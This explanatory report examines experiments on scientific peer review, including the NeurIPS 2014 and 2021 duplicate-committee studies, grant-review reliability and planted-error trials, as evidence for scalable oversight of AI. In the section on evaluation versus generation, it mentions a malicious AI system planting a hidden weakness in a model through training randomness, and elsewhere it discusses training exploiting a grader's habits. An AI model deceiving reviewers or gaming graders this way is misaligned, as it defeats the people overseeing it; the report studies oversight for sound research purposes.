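# What experiments on scientific peer review reveal about verifying work beyond one's expertise

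## What reviewers check, and how this resembles overseeing AI

Peer review is the assessment of research by other researchers before a journal publishes it, a conference accepts it or a funder pays for it. Boudreau (2026) writes in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* that routine outside review, hidden names, standard scoring forms and fixed timetables came in gradually and became common in many fields only in recent decades. He counts 52 published studies up to 2025 in which researchers intervened in a working review system at a journal, conference or funding agency. Other experiments have tested reviewers outside live systems.

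Beyond science policy, these experiments are also useful for AI oversight. Reviewers have to judge claims whose authors usually know the subject better than they do, and AI developers are in a similar position when a system's work exceeds the expertise of the people who must approve it.

### From submission to decision

The editor of a medical journal reads a manuscript and either rejects it without consulting anyone or sends it to outside experts and weighs their reports. Under *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a journal doesn't have to follow its reviewers' recommendations, favourable or not. The editor is responsible for everything the journal publishes and can reject an article even after accepting it if concerns arise about the integrity of the work. Editors must give reviewers all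 the material that may be relevant to their evaluation. Journals differ in how many reviewers they use and whether reviewers learn the authors' names.

A large conference has too many papers for one editor. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, received 21,575 submissions to its main track in 2025, up from 9,467 in 2020. It needed 20,518 reviewers, 1,663 area chairs, who each act as editor for a batch of papers, and 199 senior area chairs above them. These figures come from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Reviewers bid for the papers they would like to read, and software assigns papers based partly on those bids and partly on reviewers' expertise. In 2025 the organisers gave bids less weight because they had evidence that some participants were colluding, and they accepted that relying more on the software probably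 introduced another kind of noise.

The reviewers see a main text of at most nine pages, with references, optional appendices and a checklist on matters such as reproducibility and ethics. Authors may attach code and data in a separate file. Under its *Main Track Handbook*, NeurIPS (2026) hides the names of authors and reviewers from each other. Reviewers write an assessment and score the paper from 1 to 4 on each of quality, clarity, significance and originality. They also give an overall score from 1 to 6 and rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. In the NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines, quality mainly means that the work is technically sound and that the evidence supports the claims. Reviewers for AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, must state explicitly whether they found major errors, such as an incorrect theorem, and must list keywords for their own expertise beside those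 for the paper.

Authors then answer the reviews in writing, the reviewers discuss the answers, and the area chair writes a summary judgement and settles the decision with a senior colleague. In NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), the organisers told area chairs that how they combine the reviews "largely determines our program". Area chairs do not have to follow the reviewers' scores. In 2025 they sometimes found serious faults that every reviewer had missed, so NeurIPS rejected some highly rated papers. It also accepted papers that area chairs had defended against the reviewers.

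### A check of the report

Reviewers judge a paper's plausibility, rigour and coherence indirectly, from the choice of methods, the course of the argument and the fit with what the field already believes. Boudreau writes that they do not replicate the experiment or reanalyse the data.

NeurIPS does not require reviewers to read the supplementary material, where code and data go. Reviewers of theory papers need not verify every line of a proof, but they should examine the core arguments closely enough to have high confidence in the result. Reviewers who choose 3 on the five-point confidence scale declare that they are "fairly confident" but that the mathematics and other details "were not carefully checked". Only reviewers who choose 5 say they checked those details carefully. The handbook advises area chairs to disregard the confidence score, since it may reflect personality more than knowledge.

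According to the ICMJE, some medical journal editors ask an independent biostatistician to analyse a clinical trial's data before they accept the paper, while others only ask authors to say whether outsiders may see the data. Under the weaker rule, a reviewer has little way to tell whether the measurements behind a well-made table were ever taken.

### The claim that checking is easier than producing

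Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks where the systems know or can do more than their supervisors. Developers need these methods because of how they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer, which works only as long as people can tell good output from bad. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023), an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, argued that AI systems take on harder tasks as they improve, while the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate does not rise with them. Leike proposed having AI help with the evaluation. For example, a person who would never find a certain bug in a large program can often confirm it once a second model has pointed to the line and supplied an input that triggers it.

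The remedy depends on the general claim that "evaluation is easier than generation". Leike (2022), in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, supports this claim with examples from many areas. Most computer scientists believe that a large class of problems have solutions that are quick to verify but slow to find. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play. Buyers can compare smartphones they could not build, and employers assess staff in far less time than the staff spend working.

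Academic research is the hardest of Leike's examples and the most important here, because he wants AI systems to do alignment research and people to judge it. He concedes that funders have few tools for telling good research from bad and that counts of papers and citations encourage gaming. But he finds encouraging evidence in an experiment in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers. He estimates that writing a paper for the conference takes more than 1,000 hours. Four reviews at three hours each take 12 hours. Yet the committees reached the same verdict on 77% of papers, and agreed 94% of the time on whether a paper belonged in the top group chosen for talks.

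Leike's argument has merit, though the figures support it less strongly than he suggests. He calls the 77% agreement much higher than that between OpenAI's paid raters, but he puts theirs at 70 to 80%, a range that includes 77%. Some of the agreement would also occur by chance, as the arithmetic below shows. Leike writes that his conclusion holds at least for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, and he leaves open whether such papers advance knowledge.

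Leike also names exceptions. It is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a scrawl is your signature, and easier to encrypt a picture than to recognise one in encrypted form. Work designed to mislead may also be much harder to evaluate than honest work. For example, a malicious system could plant a hidden weakness in a model by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer unaware of the trick would pass the code. He adds that if the reviewer is afraid to run the code, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

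Last, Leike considers what would follow if alignment research were no easier to judge than to produce. A person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to find the solution independently. Leike finds this implausible, and it does suggest that checking must be somewhat easier than producing in any field that makes collective progress. It does not show how much easier, or whether the difference is the same everywhere. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that some kinds of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others, and is most hopeful about automating those.

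### Authors, graders and rewards

Scalable oversight aims to train models to give true answers even where no person knows or can verify the truth. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, observes that science has a long record of discovering truths that nobody knew before, and asks which scientific habits a training method could copy. He compares peer review to training a model against a grader, which may be a person or a second model that has learned to imitate people's preferences. The grader scores each output, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Researchers adapt in the same way to what their colleagues reward.

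Hubinger is sceptical of this route. He thinks it works in mathematics, where others can easily check progress, though even there an author can exaggerate a result's importance. For other fields, he points to the replication crisis, in which many published findings failed to hold up when others repeated the studies. He blames the pressure to please reviewers, which he says led whole disciplines into p-hacking, or trying one analysis after another until something is statistically significant. He credits most good science to people who care about a problem and share their findings in good faith. He also gives weight to experiments with clear outcomes and to markets that pay for ideas that work. This is a judgement about the history of science, not a measurement, but it shows why any reading of the evidence has to consider how hard authors are trying to get past reviewers.

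The parts of the two systems line up roughly as follows.

| Part | In peer review | In AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The researchers who did the work | The AI system whose output needs approval |
| Reviewer | An outside expert with a few hours to spare | A human rater, a grader model, or a person with an AI assistant |
| Editor | A journal editor or area chair, who weighs the reviews and decides | The developer, who decides whether to use the output and how judgements enter training |
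| Reward | Publication, and the jobs and grants that follow from it | The score that training pushes the model to raise |

The analogy is weakest in the last row. A researcher submits a handful of papers a year and learns slowly what reviewers like. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, Leike puts the numbers at about 50,000 human comparisons and 300,000 training episodes. Training therefore puts far more pressure on a grader's exploitable habits than researchers put on those of a journal's reviewers. However, developers also have powers over a model that no editor has over an author.

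What makes the reviewer's position weak, in either column, is a gap in knowledge, in time and in access to the underlying data.

Scalable oversight is mainly about gaps in knowledge. This report uses "capability gap" to mean how far an author's knowledge or skill on a task exceeds the reviewer's. New subjects widen this gap. NeurIPS concedes that its pool of reviewers may not be qualified for some recent topics, and that even experienced reviewers struggle where a community of experts is still forming. Specialisation also widens it, since a single paper may combine more methods than any one reviewer has mastered. Aczel, Barwich and colleagues (2025), in *The present and future of peer review*, note that people with the right expertise often lack the time and incentive to read carefully.

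Leike's estimate of 1,000 hours against 12 shows how large the gap in time is. His example of nutritional supplements, a market where checking fails, illustrates the gap in access. Buyers cannot tell what a pill contains without expensive laboratory equipment, and poor products flood the market. A reviewer who has the manuscript but not the data is in much the same position. An editor can narrow these two gaps by paying for longer reviews or demanding the raw data, but neither step teaches a reviewer a method that only the author understands. When an experiment finds that reviewers failed, it therefore matters which gap caused the failure. A failure from haste is weak evidence of how the same people would do against a more knowledgeable author if they had a month.

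### Measuring a reviewer

The detection rate is the share of real errors that a reviewer reports. If a paper contains ten errors and the reviewer reports three, the detection rate is 30%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that a reviewer wrongly reports as faulty. A reviewer who objects to four of twenty correct proofs has a false alarm rate of 20%. Either rate is misleading without the other, since a reviewer who objects to every proof has a detection rate of 100% but also a false alarm rate of 100%.

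Both require somebody to know where the errors are. To get around this in AI oversight, Leike recommended taking a real answer from a model, introducing a subtle flaw, and showing evaluators either the original or the flawed version at random. Some evaluators have an AI assistant and others don't, and the difference in how often they find the flaw measures how much the assistant helps. Peer review researchers had long used planted errors in much the same way, and Aczel and colleagues cite such work as evidence that reviewers often miss major errors.

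Most studies have no such key to the right answers and measure agreement instead. Raw agreement flatters reviewers when most papers meet the same fate. Suppose two committees each accept a quarter of submissions, close to the 24.52% that NeurIPS accepted in 2025, and suppose they choose at random. They will both accept 6.25% of papers and both reject 56.25%, and so agree on 62.5% without having read a word. Agreement beyond chance corrects for this. The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible above chance:

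κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

At that acceptance rate, Leike's 77% agreement gives a kappa of (0.77 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If each committee picked one paper in twenty for the top group, random choice would give 90.5% agreement, and the kappa for his 94% would be about 0.37. Leike is right that the committees shared a signal, and it was moderate in strength.

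Where reviewers give scores, the corresponding measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between papers rather than between reviewers. If differences between papers contribute a variance of 1, and differences between reviewers of the same paper contribute a variance of 2, the intraclass correlation is 1 / (1 + 2), or 0.33. A meta-analysis of 45 studies that Aczel and colleagues cite found an average correlation of 0.34 between two reviewers' ratings of the same paper. It found no sign that agreement was higher in the natural sciences than in the humanities, or that it had improved since the 1970s. If the reviewers are interchangeable, that correlation equals the intraclass correlation, so roughly a third of the variation in one reviewer's scores comes from differences between papers.

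Averaging reviewers' scores makes them more consistent. If individual reviewers' scores correlate at 0.34, the mean score of four reviewers would correlate at about 0.67 with the mean score of another four.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

A score can become more stable without becoming more accurate. Suppose two reviewers trained in the same laboratory read ten papers, each containing a statistical mistake that their training never covered. They may accept the same five and reject the rest. Kappa is then 1, but the detection rate for the mistake is zero. Mistakes that several reviewers tend to make together are called correlated errors, and adding a third reviewer from the same laboratory would not remove them. Conversely, if one reviewer knows the statistics and another the chemistry, each may find the half of the errors that the other misses. Their reports will seem to disagree, but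 an editor who reads both will learn of every error.

Researchers disagree about what the low agreement figures mean. Aczel and colleagues argue that reviewers who disagree with each other cannot claim to speak for their field, which weakens the idea that review guarantees quality. Boudreau expects disagreement even in a healthy system, because expertise is narrow and shapes what a reviewer notices, and because the shared training that produces similar verdicts in settled areas gives less guidance at the frontier. Agreement figures alone cannot settle the question, because that would require knowing which reviewer was right.

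That is seldom possible at the time of review. Boudreau argues that finishing a study settles whether the authors carried it out, but not whether the result is valid, how widely it applies or whether anyone will find it useful. Even correctness often becomes clear only when others replicate the work, criticise it or build on it. This difficulty is inherent in the task, because a real contribution goes beyond existing knowledge, which is all reviewers have to judge it by.

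To sort out what an experiment on peer review can establish, Boudreau writes the evaluation that reviewer *i* gives to submission *j* as

evaluation*ᵢⱼ* = *g*(*Qⱼ*, *Aⱼ*, *Rᵢ*, *S*) + *εᵢⱼ*

*Q* stands for the submission and its true quality, *A* for the author's characteristics, such as reputation and affiliation, and *R* for the reviewer's expertise and outlook. *S* is the system, including how reviewers are assigned, what information they receive and how an editor combines their verdicts. The function *g* is unknown, and *ε* is the remaining variation. In ordinary review, *Q*, *A*, *R* and *S* are correlated. Well-known authors send their papers to particular journals, whose editors choose particular reviewers, so a correlation between fame and acceptance, for example, could have many causes.

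Experimenters try to hold some of the terms fixed. When they send one paper to two sets of reviewers, *Q* stays the same while *R* changes, and the spread in the verdicts shows how much they depend on the choice of reviewers. When experimenters plant an error, they change *Q* in a known way, so they know the right answer about that fault even though the paper's overall merit remains unknown. Boudreau cautions that a doctored paper is artificial. The soundness, novelty and presentation of real work arise together, and an inserted fault may be easier or harder to see than one that a paper's own authors made and failed to notice.

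## Experiments in which the same work is reviewed twice

The best-known early attempt to put the same work through review twice used articles that journals had already published.

### Published articles sent back to their journals

Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci (1982) took 12 articles by psychologists from leading departments and resubmitted them to the journals that had published them 18 to 32 months earlier. They replaced the authors with invented people at invented institutions, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential". Three journals noticed the duplicate. Of the other nine, eight rejected the article, and 16 of the 18 referees advised rejection.

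Boudreau gives several reasons for caution. The referees could see the authors' names, and an odd affiliation may have made them doubt the authors' training or resources. The field had moved on since the first submission, so the articles may have looked dated. Some referees may also have suspected a duplicate and advised rejection without saying why. Peters and Ceci had also planned to resubmit rejected papers under famous names, but editors detected the project and institutions intervened. The study could therefore find reversals in only one direction.

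The number of rejections is also less striking than it looks, because these journals normally rejected about 80% of submissions. If they had rejected 80% at random, they would have turned down at least eight of nine articles 44% of the time. The result is consistent with random decisions, but it doesn't establish that the decisions were random, because there were only nine articles and their listed authors had been changed.

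### The NeurIPS experiment of 2014

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the NeurIPS programme in 2014, avoided most of these problems by running both reviews at the same time (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). They divided the reviewers into two committees at random, and the area chairs by hand so that both committees covered the same subjects. Both committees reviewed 170 of the 1,678 submissions, chosen at random. Authors answered each set of reviews separately, and the conference accepted any paper that either committee wanted. Before seeing the results, Cortes predicted that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers, and Lawrence 20%.

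Four papers dropped out, which left 166.

| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 | 122 |
| Total | 43 | 123 | 166 |

The committees split on 22 + 21 = 43 papers, or 25.9%. To see how good that is, suppose each had chosen at random at its own acceptance rate, 25.9% for the first and 26.5% for the second. They would both have accepted 0.259 × 0.265 = 6.9% of papers and both rejected 0.741 × 0.735 = 54.5%. They would have agreed on 61.3% and split on 38.7%. Their actual agreement was 74.1%, so

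κ = (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613) ≈ 0.33

In other words, the committees avoided about a third of the disagreement that chance would have produced.

The same table shows more disagreement when only accepted papers are counted. The second committee rejected 21 of the 43 papers the first accepted, and the first rejected 22 of the 44 the second accepted, so about half of the accepted papers would have been different if the other committee had decided. Committees choosing at random would have rejected about 74% of each other's choices. The estimate of one half is rough because so few papers were accepted. Cortes and Lawrence calculate that between 38% and 64% of accepted papers would be accepted again.

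About 49% of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other, though some early accounts put the figure at 57%. The higher figure comes from *The NIPS Experiment* (2014), a blog post by the computer scientist Eric Price, who knew how many papers the committees had disagreed on but not how many each had accepted. He assumed that each had accepted 22.5% of its 166 papers, the conference's overall target, which would be 37 or 38. Dividing 21 or 22 rejections by 37 or 38 acceptances gives about 57%. The committees in fact accepted 43 and 44 papers, which gives about 49%. Price's confidence interval of 40% to 75% includes that figure, but his headline that most accepted papers would be rejected went slightly too far.

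The two committees' average scores for a paper correlated at 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence split every score from that year's conference into a part shared by all the paper's reviewers, a part reflecting the reviewer's general leniency, and a part specific to that reviewer and paper. Once they removed leniency, the shared part had a variance of 1.28 and the specific part 1.27. They conclude that half of a typical score is opinion that other reviewers do not share.

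They take this as consistent with the correlation of 0.55, but the correlation should have been higher. Each committee had at least three reviewers per paper, and averaging three scores should cancel much of the individual opinion, so the committees' averages should correlate at 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75. The lower figure suggests that reviewers on the same committee shared an influence that the other committee did not. One possible influence is discussion, since reviewers of a paper talked to each other before the decision.

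### The repeat in 2021

By 2021 NeurIPS received more than five times as many papers as in 2014, and many researchers believed that reviewing had become more random. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* how that year's programme chairs tested this belief. The chairs copied a random 10% of submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair. Nobody on the committees knew of the experiment, whereas in 2014 the area chairs had known which papers were duplicates.

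Of the 882 papers, both committees accepted 99 and rejected 462. They disagreed on 203, or 23.0%, compared with the 35.1% expected by chance. Authors withdrew the other 118 after seeing their reviews. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that the conference's growth had made the process noisier.

Leike's figure of 77% agreement matches this experiment. The earlier estimate of kappa, 0.39, was based on an assumed acceptance rate of 25%, but the committees accepted 22.7% of papers on average, and the actual counts give 0.34. That is still slightly too high, because it counts the 118 withdrawals as agreed rejections. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers, and kappa is about 0.31.

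The committees agreed far less about which papers were best. One chose 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. The committees still agreed on about 94% of papers, because nearly every paper was on neither list. Kappa is about 0.08, below the 0.37 that follows from assuming that each committee selected one paper in twenty. Leike's second figure is therefore poor evidence that reviewers can recognise outstanding work.

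Some authors weakened the design somewhat by putting most of their effort into the copy with better scores, although the chairs had asked them to answer both sets of reviews independently. For 50 papers, they responded only to the reviews of that copy, and only two of those papers were accepted. This uneven effort may explain why the duplicated papers had a lower acceptance rate than the rest, 22.7% against 25.8%.

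No conference appears to have published another two-committee experiment on this scale since then. The newest large body of evidence on repeated judgements comes from research funders.

### Grant proposals

Reviewers of grant proposals have no results to check, so they must predict whether the work will succeed. In *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981), Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon had 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) reviewed again, 50 each from chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. Half had been funded. Four or five referees had originally assessed each proposal, and about a dozen new referees scored it. The old and new average ratings had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.66, depending on the field. If the NSF had used the new ratings, it would have made the opposite funding decision on 25 to 30% of the proposals.

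Since NSF had funded half the sample, random decisions would have reversed 50% of the outcomes. Kappa was therefore between 0.4 and 0.5, somewhat better than at NeurIPS. However, Boudreau points out that the second round used more reviewers, chose them differently and had no money at stake. Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist who examined the study, complained that the published report left readers to guess at crucial details.

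*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) reports a much bleaker result. The researchers closely copied the procedures of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. They recruited 43 experienced reviewers to score 25 cancer proposals and matched reviewers to proposals by expertise. The intraclass correlation for overall scores was 0.00, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. Reviewers also disagreed about how many weaknesses a proposal had, with a correlation of 0.02. Pier and colleagues concluded that the outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the research.

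The difference between 0.6 and zero is smaller than it appears, because the NSF study compared averages over many reviewers, while the intraclass correlation in the NIH study describes a single reviewer. The NIH sample was also small, with about three reviews for each of 25 proposals, and NIH eventually funded all of them. Sixteen were funded on first submission. The other nine were funded after revision, but the study used their original, unsuccessful versions.

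A larger study of the same kind puts the figure slightly above zero. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) used scores from 412 scientists on 48 proposals, with about 26 reviews of each. They estimate that the average of three reviewers has a reliability of 0.2 and that reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. That implies about 0.08 for a single reviewer, a value that Pier and colleagues could not exclude. But all of these proposals, too, eventually won funding.

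Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, studied 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, including reviews of rejected proposals. For the three smaller funders, the intraclass correlation of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging the four or five reviews a proposal typically received raised it to between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, these funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per proposal.

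Journal reviewing is not obviously more consistent than conference reviewing. *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (2014) cites a meta-analysis that found a mean kappa of 0.17 between individual reviewers' ratings. The NeurIPS kappa is about twice as high, but it measures agreement between whole committees' decisions, which should be more stable than one person's opinion.

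Panel discussion does not necessarily make verdicts more reliable. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement before and after panels met, on a scale like that of kappa. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterward, agreement within a panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels that had discussed the same proposals was −0.05, so each panel had reached a consensus that the others did not share. Similarly, at NeurIPS in 2021, the two committees reached opposite verdicts on 24 papers, though each was unanimous. A group that looks certain after discussion may therefore give little more assurance than one of its members.

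### Filtering and ranking

Boudreau argues that critics have misread these studies. He thinks peer review is fairly reliable at filtering out unacceptable work but unreliable at ranking the work that passes. A field's shared standards are enough to reject a flawed submission, but not to rank two good papers at the frontier of research.

The choice of sample explains some of the worst results. An intraclass correlation depends on how much the submissions differ as well as on how well reviewers judge them. In the earlier example, a variance of 1 between papers and 2 between reviewers gave 0.33. If a study keeps only strong papers and the variance between them falls to 0.1, the correlation drops to 0.1 / 2.1, or about 0.05, even though the reviewers are the same and just as careful. *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive SIA Modules* (2024) describes a demonstration of this effect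 with grant reviews, based on work by Elena Erosheva and colleagues. Samples with a narrow range of quality often gave a reliability of zero even when reliability across all proposals was adequate.

So the NIH study, even with its result of zero, does not show whether reviewers can tell a good proposal from a bad one. Boudreau cites both the NSF and NIH studies as evidence that reviewers reliably identify proposals well below the funding line, but by his own account both samples consisted of competitive proposals, so neither study provides much evidence about weak ones.

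Price showed that two opposite explanations fit the 2014 NeurIPS table equally well, since both would produce split decisions on about a quarter of papers. In one, reviewers reliably reject the worst half of submissions and choose at random among the rest, so they filter well but cannot rank. In the other, they reliably recognise the best 7% and choose at random among the other 93%, so they can spot excellence but cannot filter. The table alone cannot show which is right.

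The 2021 data are more informative because area chairs also recorded which decisions they would have been willing to change. Beygelzimer and colleagues used these notes to work out what would have happened if the conference had been stricter or more lenient. In the table below, improvement over chance is the share of the disagreement expected from random decisions that the committees avoided. This measure is nearly the same as kappa.

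| Papers counted as accepted | Share of all papers | Improvement over chance | One committee's choices that the other rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks and special mentions only | 3.1% | 8% | 88.8% |
| Accepted papers, except those that chairs would have given up | 16.0% | 25% | 63.2% |
| Accepted papers | 22.7% | 35% | 50.6% |
| Accepted papers, plus rejected ones that chairs would have let in | 34.4% | 35% | 42.7% |

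Agreement was lowest at the top, as expected under Boudreau's interpretation. However, kappa tends to fall when a category is rare, even if reviewers judge equally well at every level. Suppose the two committees' opinions follow a bell curve with the same correlation throughout, set to match the 35% in the third row. The four rows would then show about 21%, 32%, 35% and 37%. The real figures fall faster towards the top, but the first row is based on just three shared papers, compared with about six under this model. The pattern therefore fits Boudreau's claim but doesn't strongly support it. The first row may also be low for a simpler reason, which is that senior chairs chose talks partly for their appeal to a broad audience.

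Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared the submitted papers' review scores with a measure from outside the review process, the number of citations each paper had received. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and the logarithm of citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, most of which had appeared elsewhere, and found a correlation of 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones.

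Part of this contrast has the same cause as the zero in the NIH study. Accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which makes any correlation harder to detect. If scores followed a bell curve, this alone would reduce the correlation from 0.22 to about 0.15. The observed 0.05 is lower than that by about two standard errors, so some real difference probably remains. But even a correlation of 0.22 is weak, since it means scores account for only about 5% of the variation in citations. One rejected paper collected more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. The 584 rejected papers that could not be traced may also have followed a different pattern.

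Reviewers' other answers predicted citations slightly better. Among accepted papers, the correlation with citations was 0.16 for a separate question about potential impact and 0.25 for reviewers' confidence in their own reviews. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that confidence reflects how clearly a paper is written, and that clear papers attract more citations. If so, the answer that best predicted citations reflected presentation more than correctness.

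Whether reviewers agree more about weak grant proposals than strong ones depends on how agreement is measured. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a proposal deserved funding for 81 to 82% of the weaker proposals and only 33 to 35% of the top ones. This appears to strongly support the filtering view, but the two reviewers' scores were further apart for the weaker proposals. Scores below the funding threshold covered a much wider range, so two reviewers could differ a lot about how bad a proposal was and still agree to reject it.

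The filtering view is plausible, but these experiments support only a modest version of it. A correct paper can still be "unacceptable" here if it falls below a competitive bar. Of the rejected NeurIPS papers, 427 later appeared in other venues. If Boudreau is right about why filtering works, it depends on knowledge that reviewers already share. It should then help least when an author's mistake lies in a method the reviewers don't understand, which is the case that matters most for scalable oversight.

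### What a split verdict can reveal

If every paper had one correct verdict, exactly one committee would be wrong in each split. The 43 splits in 2014 would mean at least 43 mistakes among 332 verdicts, or 13%. The 203 splits in 2021 would mean an error rate of at least 11.5%. These are minimums because both committees could also have reached the same wrong verdict on other papers.

Forscher and colleagues found that reviewers agreed most about the investigator, while a proposal's scientific significance was among the hardest qualities to agree on. Reviewers may have agreed about investigators because anyone can count past grants and publications. Forscher and colleagues warn that such shortcuts can lead reviewers to agree without making their judgments accurate.

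Even the minimum holds only if each paper has one correct verdict. In 2021 the organisers showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had split, and received comments on 99 of the 203. In 48% of responses, the chair said that the paper was borderline and that there had been no real disagreement. In 45% the chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% the chair thought the other committee had been right. If decisions that chairs were willing to change count as agreement, the split rate falls from 23% to 16%.

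In some other splits, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The conference rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because the chairs thought each had a fatal flaw. In two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. These cases are a small fraction of the 203, but they include only flaws that at least one committee noticed. Finding out how many flaws both would miss requires experiments with planted errors.

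Specialists may also disagree because each has noticed something real. Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers chosen for their expertise in a proposal's subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members, by about 15% of the average level of disagreement. They had predicted that the experts would agree more. Reviewers' stable habits, such as a tendency to disagree with colleagues on every proposal, explained only 3% of the variation. The experts' greater disagreement fits Boudreau's expectation that specialists will disagree, though we can't tell from the scores whether their objections were correct.

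Averaging reviewers' scores can waste what the experts among them know. Suppose one reviewer finds a broken proof and gives a paper 2 out of 10, while two others miss it and give 8. The average is 6, which was a borderline score at NeurIPS in 2014, so a chair who looked only at the average might let the paper in. Reading the first reviewer's objection would allow the chair to check the proof.

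## Experiments that plant errors in papers

To find out how many errors reviewers miss altogether, medical journals planted some in papers and sent the papers to their own reviewers.

### How much the reviewers found

For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) had accepted but not yet printed. *Peer review* (Martyn, 2011) describes these as errors of method, analysis and interpretation. The researchers sent the paper to 420 reviewers on the journal's list, and 221 returned a report. These reviewers commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

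The trial mainly tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who the authors are, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither changed the number of weaknesses they found.

William Baxt and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, sent a made-up manuscript to reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. It reported a trial in which a drug relieved migraine, and it contained ten major errors. The 203 reviewers who replied missed about two-thirds of them, and 68% did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions, which a reader could discover by comparing the two.

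The largest study came out of a trial of reviewer training at the BMJ. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report how 607 reviewers did on three test papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. The researchers took published accounts of randomised trials, which compare treatments by assigning people to them by chance, removed the authors' names, changed the titles and then added the errors. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. Before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper.

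| Trial | Major errors planted | Average number found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 | about 3.4 | about 34% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 | 2.58 | 29% |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper | 9 | 2.71 | 30% |
| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 9 | 3.0 | 33% |

The rates are similar, even though the trials used different papers and two journals. The last two rows include reviewers who had received training, so those rates are slightly higher than they would be for untrained reviewers alone. All the papers came from clinical medicine, and the rate may differ in mathematics or machine learning.

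Reviewers were much better at finding some errors than others. In all three of Schroter's papers, the error they reported most often was biased randomisation, where something other than chance influenced who received which treatment. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it. They were worst at finding errors about the study's context. Biased randomisation is a standard thing to look for in a trial, and courses on clinical research cover it. A mismatch between results and conclusions appears on fewer checklists, and most of Baxt's reviewers missed the one in the paper they reviewed. Reviewers probably find mostly the faults they already have in mind when they start reading, although two studies are weak evidence for that.

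### Finding errors and reaching a verdict

Reviewers who found more errors gave harsher verdicts. The 15 of Baxt's reviewers who recommended accepting the paper had found 17% of the major errors, the 67 who asked for revisions had found 30%, and the 117 who recommended rejection had found 39%. Reviewers at the BMJ who did not recommend rejection also found fewer errors than those who did. Under 40% of the reviewers who did not recommend rejection noticed the biased randomisation.

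But most reviewers in the BMJ trial made the right recommendation while missing more than two-thirds of the errors. The test papers were so poor that reviewers should have recommended rejecting them, according to Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*. Of the reviewers who stayed in the trial, 70% recommended rejecting the first paper, as did 58% of those who later dropped out.

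This helps explain why people draw such different lessons from the same experiments. Richard Smith, who edited the BMJ at the time, says most reviewers miss most errors, "some of them egregious". Boudreau concludes that the experimental evidence as a whole does not show peer review to be highly ineffective. Smith is right about the detection rate. Boudreau's view is easier to defend if the purpose of review is to keep out very bad papers, because a reviewer has nine chances to find a reason to reject a paper with nine major errors. If a paper has only one major error, a single reviewer would miss it about seven times in ten at these rates.

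Missed errors also do more damage when the verdict is to revise. If a paper has nine errors and the reviewer lists three, the authors may fix those three and resubmit the paper with the other six, and it now looks as though it has survived criticism.

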